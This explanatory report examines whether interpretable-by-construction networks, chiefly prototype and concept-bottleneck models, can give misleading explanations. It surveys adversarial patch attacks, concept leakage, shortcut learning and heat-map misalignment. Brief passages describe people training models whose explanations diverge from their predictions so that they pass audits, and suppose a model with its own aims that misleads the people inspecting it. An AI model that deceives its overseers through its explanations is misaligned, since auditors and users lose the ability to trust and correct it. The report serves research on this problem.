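# Can a model that is interpretable by construction still learn to give misleading explanations?

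## What interpretable by construction promises, and what training rewards

A neural network is interpretable by construction when it computes its output from parts that its designers intended people to read. These parts include patches of example images, concepts with names like "bone spur", a few words selected from a longer text, and connections few enough to trace by hand. Many researchers say "inherently" or "intrinsically" interpretable instead. It is more common to train a network without trying to make it readable and then explain it with a separate tool, which is called post-hoc explanation.

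The designer of an interpretable network chooses how its parts combine, but training determines most of what those parts represent. Because training mainly rewards correct outputs, a model can work even if the label on a part is wrong.

### How training works, and what it leaves open

A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, engineers choose a loss, a formula whose value is high when the network's outputs are far from the right answers on a set of examples and low when they are close. They start with random parameters and compute the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Then they move every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) write this task as finding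 the parameters θ that minimise L(f(z; θ), y), where z is the input, y the right answer, f the network and L the loss. They add that little in this formula bears on how easy the resulting function is to understand.

Training a network only on its outputs can leave the meaning of its internal values open. Suppose a network has to multiply its input x by 6 in two steps, h = a·x and then output = b·h. The squared error, (ab − 6)²x², is zero whenever ab = 6, for example when a = 2 and b = 3 or when a = 1 and b = 6. The gradient is also zero at all of these points, so training stops at whichever one it reaches, which depends on the starting values. If somebody labels h "twice the input", the label is correct only if a = 2, and testing the outputs can't show whether it is.

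Real networks have far more of this slack. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on examples held back from training. The paper gives cases from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics where such predictors can behave very differently once in use. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) summarises work showing that equally good models can also yield different post-hoc explanations, and that disagreement between their predictions does not reliably indicate disagreement between their explanations.

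A readable architecture leaves less room for misleading explanations but does not rule them out. The toy network is just two multiplications in a row, about as transparent as a network can be, and its label can still be wrong.

### The case for models that explain themselves

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A post-hoc explanation is usually a second model that approximates a black box (a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret). Rudin argues that the approximation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those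 are.

A model fitted to imitate another can predict its outputs well and still give a false account of how they are computed. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to it, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can closely mimic one that uses only age and criminal history.

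A model that people can read directly doesn't need a second model to imitate it. In Rudin's example, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicts re-arrest in data from Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. Rudin argues that we can expect such models elsewhere because data often permit many different accurate models. Rudin calls these the Rashomon set, and a large enough set probably contains a readable model.

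The argument is strongest for tables of data, where the inputs already mean something, such as a person's age in a court record. Barbiero and colleagues observe that linear models and decision trees assume their inputs carry human meaning, and this assumption fails for pixels and raw text. A network for images has to learn its own intermediate quantities, which people then interpret. Rudin extends the argument to this case, writing that the explanations from a network that compares images with stored examples "are the actual computations of the model". This is right about the arithmetic, but the Rashomon argument now also gives a reason for doubt. If many accurate models exist, many may share one readable architecture while their parts stand for different things.

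Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, answered Rudin directly: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example was attention, the weights that determine how much a language network draws on each word. Researchers had treated attention as inherently interpretable until tests cast doubt on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also separated plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. A judge given a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one given none. They expected every method to fail a strict yes-or-no test of faithfulness, so they asked for measures of degree.

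### Four designs

Prototype networks classify an image by its resemblance to stored examples, called prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, in which each prototype is a vector taken from a patch of a training image. To identify a bird's species, for example, the network adds up weighted similarity scores. Training uses only the species names, without labels for parts such as heads or wings.

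A concept bottleneck model predicts values for a set of human-chosen concepts, then computes its answer from those values alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents one that grades knee arthritis from x-rays using ten clinical concepts, and another that identifies birds using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A radiologist who disagrees with a concept value can overwrite it and see how the grade changes, an operation called an intervention.

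*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) describes select-then-predict models, which have two networks. A selector picks a short piece of the text, and a predictor makes its prediction from that piece. Engineers train the two together, without labels showing which words the selector should pick.

The newest family consists of language models with sparse connections or named units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most connection weights forced to zero. Their circuits, the small sets of units and connections that carry out a given task, were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of comparable loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually. Other models pass each word prediction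 through named concepts. The largest of these is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs.

### What an architecture can guarantee

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, Guide Labs, August 2026) has the most useful vocabulary for describing what these designs deliver. It treats a concept as a quantity that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person reads. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly states which internal quantities produced the output and by how much. It is semantically faithful if the description correctly and fully conveys what the quantity encodes. The paper breaks these two kinds of faithfulness into five conditions and links each to a choice in the model's design or training.

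| Condition | What it requires | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness (causal) | The quantities in the explanation take part in computing the output | Architecture |
| Agreement (causal) | The explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters a quantity | Architecture |
| Validity (causal) | Training has covered the kind of alteration in question | Training objective |
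| Interpretation (semantic) | The description is accurate about what the quantity encodes | Concept labels and extra loss terms |
| Coverage (semantic) | The named quantities account for at least a set share of the prediction, with the remainder reported | Extra loss terms |

Nativeness excludes, for instance, much of the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before its answer. Barbiero and colleagues tested whether the language model Qwen2.5's predictions depended only on its written reasoning. The scores were above 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that the predictions depend on nothing else and 1 is the worst possible violation.

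Agreement follows from simple algebra when the last step of the model is a sum. The score of a possible output word y is then

score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. If a unit labelled "sports" contributes 1.6 to the score, removing that contribution lowers the score by 1.6. This holds for every setting of the parameters, so no amount of training can break it.

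It also holds regardless of what the unit encodes. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" unit that also contains hidden information about gender. The forecast of 1.6 stays correct, and all the causal conditions can be met. But a reader who trusts the label will conclude that the topic of the text moved the score, when some of the effect may have come from a person's gender. Madsen and colleagues class concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information beyond the concept, as this kind of failure. It is harder to catch than a plain mistake because someone who looks through the texts that activate the unit will find sport in them and approve the label.

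So an architecture can guarantee most of causal faithfulness, while semantic faithfulness has to be learned. Causal faithfulness still depends partly on training, because deleting a word from the input is an informative test only if the model has learned to handle missing words. The guarantee also doesn't make the whole model understandable. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it does, and the large network that turns text into concept values remains opaque.

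Barbiero and colleagues reached much the same division from a different starting point. They require that the model and user agree on what each concept means, that the output depend only on the concepts, and that the concepts combine in a way the user can follow. They compared dozens of methods and found a consensus on how to build the last two requirements into an architecture. No existing method builds in agreement on meaning. Designers assume it, train for it through the loss, or repair it afterwards. Barbiero and colleagues derive a formula that would build it in from examples ranked by people, but they leave open how to do this efficiently at scale. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) requires intermediate steps that are meaningful to people and that people can intervene on, but its definition applies the words "by construction" only to the ability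 to intervene.

Sparsity limits how a model computes, as Barbiero and colleagues note, but does not constrain what its components mean. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that a unit in a sparse model may still respond to several unrelated things.

### Training for meaning

Designers who want the labels to be true usually add a term to the loss. In the toy network, one could penalise the difference between h and 2x; then a = 2 and b = 3 is the only solution with zero loss, and the label is true. Koh and colleagues do the equivalent in their joint training, which minimises

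(error on the answer) + λ × (error on the concepts),

with λ setting how much a concept error costs relative to a wrong answer. This works well by the obvious measure. Their jointly trained bird model got only about 3% of concept values wrong.

That measure is incomplete, though. Koh and colleagues write that joint training allows the model's version of the concepts to be refined to improve prediction. For birds, they set λ at 0.01, and the jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of the pictures, compared with 24.3% when they trained the concepts first and the species predictor afterwards. Its concept error was also slightly lower. The gain may come from better concepts or from concept scores that carry extra information, and we can't tell which from these figures.

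A formal test of meaning can leave the same gap. Barbiero and colleagues propose one that penalises a model when its score for "round" is not higher for a rounder object than for a less round one. If a person rates two objects as equally round, the model can still give them different scores without penalty, and that difference can encode anything.

The labels can also be faulty, particularly when they come from another model. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a handwritten digit in steadily stronger red and had three vision-language models compare them. The models' judgements, which would have served as labels, disagreed with one another in most cases and were far from the true order. Two of the models could reverse their answer when the pictures swapped places. Yet the researchers recovered the order perfectly when they used the worst model's internal image vectors to match each picture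 to the nearest of a series of ordered examples, so those vectors contained the correct order even though the model's judgements were wrong.

### Three sources of pressure

Gaming here means that a model scores well on its training objective while its readable parts no longer mean what the reader thinks they mean. The word doesn't imply intention. Rudin uses it differently, for people who exploit a scoring system once they know how it works. Gradient descent on the ordinary objective is enough to produce gaming. If extra information in the "sports" unit lowers the loss, the parameters move towards including it and stop only where another term in the loss offsets the gain.

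A person can also make the readable parts diverge from their labels on purpose. For example, a company might want a biased model to pass an audit. Jacovi and Goldberg cite an early demonstration by Wiegreffe and Pinter, who trained models to reproduce another model's predictions while giving different explanations. In such cases the divergence doesn't have to improve accuracy, because the person can write it into the training objective. Better concept labels should help when the divergence comes from the ordinary objective, but do little against someone who controls the labels.

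The remaining possibility is that a model has aims of its own, can take into account that people inspect its readable parts, and has something to gain from misleading them. Researchers have tested this far less than the pressure of the ordinary training objective or deliberate alteration by people. The survey by Gao and colleagues does not list this possibility among its five open challenges for interpretable language models, which are evaluation, expressive power, scale, training efficiency and combination with post-hoc tools.

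## How a prototype network's idea of similarity comes apart from ours

ProtoPNet, the bird-identifying network, explains an answer by pairing patches of a new photograph with patches of old ones. It represents each patch as a list of numbers and measures how alike two patches are by the distance between their lists. Training determines which patches get similar lists. A reader judges the same pairs by eye, so the explanation is only useful if the patches the network measures as similar mostly look similar to the reader.

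### From a photograph to a vote

Chen and colleagues start with an encoder, an image network that already classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The encoder turns a 224 × 224-pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each representing one patch of the photograph. Each vector holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The space of all such vectors is called the latent space.

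A prototype is a vector of the same length. Each species has ten, so a network for 200 species has 2,000. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to each of the 49 patch vectors by subtracting the two lists entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts d into a score:

similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)).

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the squared distance d is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives log(1.01/0.0101), or about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives log(2/1.0001), or about 0.69. Two identical vectors get the maximum score, about 9.2, so only nearly identical vectors get high scores.

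The network keeps the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, a step called max-pooling. For each species, it then computes a weighted sum of these scores. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3. A reader can compare each patch with its prototype and check the sum. The explanation is causally faithful because these scores and weights produce the answer.

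### What the training objective rewards

The first stage of training adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. The weights stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. The loss is

classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of its species, averaged over all training photographs. Lowering this cost pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with the prototypes of all other species. Lowering it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

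The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. Each prototype is then exactly the encoder's output for a real patch, which the network can show as a picture. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it leaves correct and sufficiently confident predictions unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover which other patches lie near a prototype, so it doesn't cover what the prototype means. The last stage retunes the weights between prototypes and species, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero.

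The loss in this procedure depends on species names and distances, not on how anything looks to a person, and the encoder can place patches wherever the loss is lowest. Chen and colleagues write that a high score means a patch lies close to the prototype in latent space, and that this "in turn means" the photograph contains a similar concept. The closeness follows from the formula, but whether the concept is similar depends on what the encoder has learned. The concepts do match in their examples, such as a prototype whose nearest patches are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and they report that this kind of agreement is the general rule.

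The loss can also work against agreement between the network's idea of similarity and ours. *PIP-Net*, by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, illustrates this with cartoon scenes in which children are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A person would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog. But a network that places suns and dogs at the same point in latent space needs only one prototype, and neither the classification error nor the cluster cost penalises this.

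Training may also push apart parts of different species that look alike to us. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, point out that chipping sparrows and field sparrows have almost the same wing. A chipping sparrow prototype has to match that wing on chipping sparrows and ignore it on field sparrows. When they changed the last layer so that prototypes could affect only their own species' score, the average number of close neighbours a prototype had among those of other species rose, from 6.2 to 11.8 with one encoder. This suggests that the original design had been separating similar-looking parts.

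### Heads on stomachs and compressed photographs

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated the missing requirement as a testable condition that the network should rate two patches as similar if and only if a person would. They argue that a matched pair explains a decision only to someone who finds the patches similar for the same reasons the network matched them. Anyone else would have to interpret the latent vectors, which come from an opaque encoder.

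Their head-on-stomach experiment tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. They took a correctly classified photograph in which, say, a head prototype matched the bird's head, and searched for small pixel changes that would lower the prototype's score on the head and raise it somewhere else. The search followed the gradient, as training does, but adjusted the pixels instead of the parameters. It ran for 40 steps, and no colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255.

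People can barely see noise of this size, but with it added, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, gave that match a higher score than it had given the head, and still named the right species. Hoffmann and colleagues show examples for three encoders. For two of them, they also tried to move the match for each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 200 correctly classified photographs. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs with one encoder and in 93% with the other.

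Those rates are for a fairly easy target, since it was enough to move one prototype out of five, anywhere. Carefully computed noise also fools most image networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising". The result also shows that the explanation can change completely while the answer stays the same, so someone who monitors only the answers would not notice the change.

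Their other experiment, which involves no attacker, tests whether patches that look alike to people also get similar scores. They picked half of the 200 species at random and saved the photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces that people hardly notice. A similar difference between species could arise by accident when a data set combines photographs from several sources. They trained networks on the mixture and compared the scores for compressed and original versions of the same test photograph.

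Removing the compression lowered the scores sharply and often changed which prototypes scored highest. Accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same compression as the training ones, and 45% to 50% on the originals. The networks had evidently learned to use compression as a clue to the species. The explanations still showed pieces of birds, with no indication that the compression mattered.

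Hoffmann and colleagues tried a remedy for each problem. Adversarial training, which adds crafted noise to training photographs, cut the success rate of the head-on-stomach attack from 99.5% to 34% and from 93% to 27%. It also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few users would accept.

To address the JPEG problem, the researchers compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species. The scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. Accuracy on the compressed test set dropped by five to seven points, but the earlier networks had been using compression as a clue to the species. It is fairer to compare the new networks with those trained only on clean photographs. On original photographs, the new networks were at most two points less accurate, and one was slightly more accurate. Training against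 a known, specific disturbance therefore sacrifices little accuracy, while protecting against any small change sacrifices much more.

### Prototypes decoded back into images

An older kind of prototype network has a decoder that draws a picture from any vector in latent space. A prototype doesn't have to coincide with a training example, because the decoder can show what the prototype stands for. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look like a 0?*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) tested whether such pictures match the prototypes' role in the decision.

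Researchers trained a network with four layers of prototypes to separate handwritten zeros from all other digits. They copied the four prototypes of its last layer into a simpler network, froze them, and trained the rest. The simpler network was right 99.83% of the time. One of its prototypes decoded to a clear zero, and the twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros. But the final weights, converted to percentages, linked this prototype mostly to the other digits (66%). The network still classified those twelve images correctly, presumably because the other three prototypes outweighed this one.

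In a related experiment with all ten digits, García-Cuesta and colleagues fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the encoder, decoder and weights around them. The network was about as accurate as one with prototypes copied from a trained network, and its pictures were just as sharp. A prototype's numbers therefore mean little on their own, because the encoder and decoder adapt to whatever values the prototypes have, much as either multiplier in the toy network could adapt to the other.

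These networks are small, and their task of recognizing handwritten digits is easy. ProtoPNet also has protections they lack, since it assigns each prototype to a species from the start and projects it onto a photograph of that species. But Huang and colleagues found that the last stage of its training can make the weight between a prototype and its own species negative, so that resembling a prototype of a cardinal counts as evidence against a cardinal. A reader can catch this by looking at the weights, but not from the matching pictures alone.

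### How often a prototype keeps to one part

Huang and colleagues proposed two scores to measure how common the problem is, since we can't tell that from a few striking examples. They use bird photographs in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each photograph, they draw a 72 × 72 pixel box around the place where a prototype matches best and list the parts inside.

A prototype counts as consistent if the same part, such as the beak, falls inside the prototype's box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the list of parts inside the box stays exactly the same after random noise is added to the photograph.

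ProtoPNet's consistency score ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 across five encoders. By this measure, more than two thirds of its prototypes don't consistently match the same part of the bird. Its stability score ranged from 53.8 to 60.4.

Huang and colleagues also showed that better training makes prototypes much more consistent. Their version measures similarity differently, penalises overlap between prototypes of the same species, lets each prototype count only towards its own species, and keeps the encoder's deeper layers aligned with the layout of the photograph. Consistency rose to between 56.5 and 72.0 without any part labels in training, and accuracy improved too. They found that more accurate prototype networks were generally more consistent, and that ProtoPNet's consistency rose as training went on. These findings suggest that ordinary training favours meaningful prototypes, since a network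 that compares heads with stomachs will make mistakes.

The correlation has large exceptions, though, including in their own results. A combination of five ProtoTrees, networks that arrange prototypes in a decision tree, reached 87.2% accuracy but a consistency of only 16.8. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence about any particular network's prototypes.

The scores also have flaws. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) argues that the size of the box is arbitrary and notes that the labels cover only bird parts, although prototypes are known to pick up branches, oceans and human hands. The box covers about a tenth of the picture, enough to include a part that has nothing to do with the match. A prototype that matches the branch under a bird's feet could pass as a consistent foot prototype. The 80% threshold may also be too strict, since it gives no credit to a prototype that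 finds the same part in 79% of photographs.

### Training on two views of each photograph

PIP-Net is the most direct attempt to build people's sense of similarity into training. Nauta and colleagues make two altered versions of each photograph, chosen to look much like the original to a person, and train the encoder to assign corresponding patches in the two versions to the same prototype.

PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. For each patch, the encoder outputs one number per prototype, and these numbers are positive and sum to 1. If the outputs for the same patch in the two versions are z′ and z″, the alignment loss is the average over all patches of

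−log(z′ · z″).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With two prototypes, if both versions give (0.9, 0.1), the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9), the dot product is 0.18 and the loss is about 1.7. The loss reaches zero only when both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

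An encoder could achieve this by assigning every patch of every photograph to a single prototype. To prevent that, another term penalises prototypes that don't appear in a batch of photographs. For the first ten rounds, training uses only these two terms and no species names. The next 60 rounds add the classification error, which also retunes the prototypes. The final weights can't be negative, so a prototype's presence never counts against a species.

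Nauta and colleagues measured purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that contain the same body part. ProtoPNet scored 0.46 on test photographs. PIP-Net scored 0.65 with a similar encoder and 0.93 with a newer one, ConvNeXt. They did not report a score for ProtoPNet with ConvNeXt, so some of the difference between 0.46 and 0.93 may come from the encoder.

Before the classification rounds, purity was only 0.29 with the older encoder and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Training on species names then made the prototypes purer, which supports Huang and colleagues' position that accuracy and meaning can go together. It also shows that agreement between two views wasn't enough by itself to make the prototypes pure.

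The alignment loss covers only half of the condition that Hoffmann and colleagues set. It rewards the encoder for treating two versions of the same patch alike, but doesn't penalize it for assigning patches that look different to the same prototype. In the cartoon example, an encoder could assign all suns and all dogs to one prototype. The two versions of each sun or dog would still match, so the alignment loss would be zero. The term that keeps all prototypes in use makes such merging less likely, but doesn't prevent it.

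### The measurements in 2025 and 2026

The latest comparison, in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), fits this analysis. The paper tabulates consistency and stability for seven designs, taking several of the figures from earlier papers.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
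| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

PIP-Net is by far the most stable, as expected from its training on altered views. It is also much more consistent across different photographs than ProtoPNet, but half of its prototypes still fail the consistency test. Its purity score is higher, at 0.93, probably in part because purity is calculated from only each prototype's ten best matches. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, which Carretero and colleagues suggest may be because its training uses outlines of object parts from a separate model.

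Carretero and colleagues' own design, OPAL, fixes the prototypes in advance, each as its own direction in latent space, and trains the encoder to fit them. Prototypes compete for each location in the photograph, and each prototype takes its score from the single place where it matches best. Removing both mechanisms lowered consistency from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, so an engineer comparing the two versions by accuracy alone would hardly see a difference.

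In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with the same encoder and compared them on 22 measures. PIP-Net again held up best against slight changes to the photographs' colours, noise, sharpness and compression, but its prototypes overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did. Schlinge and colleagues think this is because species can share prototypes in PIP-Net, and many species share a background. The overlap measure depends on heat maps, which can be misplaced.

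ProtoPNet includes a pruning step meant to delete background prototypes. In tests by Schlinge and colleagues, pruning lowered accuracy by about one point for birds and cars, roughly the variation between training runs, and left the overlap with the background almost unchanged. They conclude that pruning had not effectively removed the background prototypes.

Lin and Wright's *Diverse by Design* (2026) reports similar problems with individual species. For one species, six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes showed nearly the same wing pattern. For the American goldfinch, five of the ten lay on the background. The ten prototypes for either species look like ten separate pieces of evidence but provide far fewer.

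Lin and Wright's remedy gives each of a species' ten prototypes its own view of the encoder's output and penalises matches outside the bird's outline. Coverage, which is high when most prototypes fall on labelled parts and most parts have a prototype, rose from 0.443 for ProtoPNet to 0.596, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 81.7%. The real gain in accuracy may be smaller, because Chen and colleagues had reported 80.1% for ProtoPNet with the same type of encoder on cropped photographs. Accuracy was best when the penalty tolerated some background, which Lin and Wright attribute to useful context at the bird's edges. The outlines mark where the bird is but don't distinguish its parts, so a prototype can avoid the penalty and still match a wing in one photograph and a belly in the next.

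## Prototype heat maps and the people who read them

People who use a prototype network see a photograph with a coloured area or a box on it, next to a piece of a training photograph, rather than the network's latent vectors. The display suggests that the similarity score came from the marked area and that this area resembles the prototype. Researchers have tested the first claim by altering pixels and the second by asking people.

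### From 49 scores to a heat map

To make a prototype's heat map, software stretches ProtoPNet's 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the photograph's 224 × 224 pixels and fills the gaps between scores with smoothly changing values. It then lays the result over the photograph in colour and draws the smallest rectangle containing the highest 5% of values.

The heat map looks much more detailed than the calculation behind it. The software expands 49 scores into 50,176 values, so each original score stands for a square of 32 × 32 pixels. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* warns that non-experts may think the network has estimated the importance of every pixel. The rectangle can also mislead, because if the highest values lie in two separate places, it includes everything between them. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based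 Classifiers*, show a case where the heat map lies on the background but the rectangle includes part of the subject.

Stretching the grid over the photograph is also valid only if the grid's top right cell describes the top right of the photograph. ProtoPNet's predictions don't depend on this, because the network keeps only the highest score for each prototype and discards its location. If the encoder swapped the grid's rows and columns in its last step, every prediction would stay the same, but the heat maps would highlight the wrong places. Ordinary encoders roughly preserve position, so the bigger problem is that each cell can depend on much more of the photograph than its own square.

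### How far one cell reaches

The receptive field of a cell is the set of input pixels that can affect its value. ProtoPNet's encoder is usually a convolutional network, in which each layer computes a value from a small window of the previous layer, often 3 × 3. A value depends on 3 × 3 pixels after one such layer, 5 × 5 after two, and 7 × 7 after three. Encoders also shrink the grid several times, and each halving doubles the distance across the photograph that every later layer's window covers.

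According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, most encoders in earlier prototype networks had an average receptive field of 100% of the image, and the lowest average was about 70%. A box around a beak marks the cell with the highest score, but that score could therefore partly reflect the wings, the branch or the sky.

The paper's own design, PixPNet, takes its grid from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each cell has a smaller receptive field. It also draws the heat map differently, giving each pixel the highest score of any cell whose receptive field includes it. For the final answer, it adds up the ten scores for each species, so a reader has ten numbers to check, compared with 4,000 for ProtoPNet.

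Accuracy was somewhat lower with smaller receptive fields. PixPNet identified 75.3% of birds correctly when a cell could depend on 9.7% of the photograph, or roughly 70 × 70 pixels. Accuracy was 79.8% at 52.5% of the photograph and 81.8% at 100%, although these versions also used different encoders. The paper describes PixPNet as the only such network that truly localises to object parts, but this can't apply to the most accurate version, whose cells can depend on the whole photograph. Comparisons with older networks are less certain because the researchers found that the original ProtoPNet code used accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, which may have inflated its published results.

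To test the heat maps, the researchers started with random noise and restored the photograph's pixels in order, from the hottest to the coldest. With a good heat map, restoring a small share of the pixels should bring back the similarity score. For the version with the 9.7% receptive field, this took 13% of the pixels with the new heat map and 84% with a stretched one.

The new heat map also raised this network's consistency score, the share of prototypes that keep to one body part, from 48.1 to 66.9, although the network itself hadn't changed. Some of the inconsistency that Huang and colleagues measured in ProtoPNet may therefore come from misplaced boxes rather than from prototypes that mix different parts. With one ResNet encoder, however, the new heat map lowered consistency from 53.5 to 47.9.

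### Changing only the pixels outside the box

A receptive field shows which pixels can affect a score, but not how much they do. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its heat map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, following the gradient for 40 steps to try to lower the score. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, it would stay the same.

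ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. The box often moved too. Sacha and colleagues measured the shift as 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover. A value of 0% means the box didn't move, and 100% means the two boxes don't overlap.

Their repair runs each training photograph through the network twice, once as normal and once with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and adds a loss term that penalises differences between the two sets of scores. They also cover random rectangles in the training photographs with noise or grey. The table compares each original network with its best repaired version, with accuracy measured on unaltered photographs.

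| Network | Shift of the box (%) | Fall in the score (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 76.4 → 76.5 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 81.6 → 82.6 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 80.8 → 81.2 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 82.5 → 82.9 |

The repair didn't reduce accuracy in these versions, though the second pass made training take about 40% longer. Too much weight on the new loss term can do harm, and ProtoTree's accuracy dropped to 72.4% at the highest setting. For TesNet, covering random rectangles was enough on its own, and the best version didn't use the new term.

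PixPNet gives a stronger guarantee, but with a bigger trade-off. Pixels outside a cell's receptive field can't affect it, whatever the network's parameters. The networks that Sacha and colleagues repaired have learned to resist changes outside the box, but the connections to those pixels remain, and a different search might find changes that still affect the score. However, the benchmark uses changes designed to be as disruptive as possible, so a fall of 23.7% doesn't mean that 23.7% of the score normally comes from outside the box.

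### Parts encoded on their own

Some newer prototype networks use vision transformers, encoders in which every image patch can use information from every other patch in each layer. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested how much such networks rely on this exchange. They encoded each region that a network gives as its explanation with all other patches removed.

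Accuracy on bird photographs fell by 33 points for two of the networks, by 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, by 48 for ProtoPFormer and by 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT's accuracy close to chance. Part of this drop could be because the networks had never had to work with isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on them, but this recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

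They also painted over the highlighted part with the image's average colour and measured how much of the original evidence the network still assigned to it. Existing networks kept 75% to 95%. If most of the evidence assigned to a beak remains after the beak is painted over, that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

Their alternative, IsoPartFormer, divides the object into six parts and encodes each one separately. A separate term for each pair of parts captures what the two show only in combination, and the final score is the sum of all the terms. In the painting-over test, it kept 3% of the evidence. Across 11 data sets, it was more accurate than the average of existing interpretable networks, although its main version has a very large encoder, which may explain some of the advantage. A "beak" score could still reflect the beak's shape, its colour or the lighting.

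### Asking people whether they believe the explanation

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce only heat maps, in 19 studies with 50 people each. The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most knew little about machine learning. The studies hid the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanations.

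In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the two rates were even closer, at 66.0% and 62.8%.

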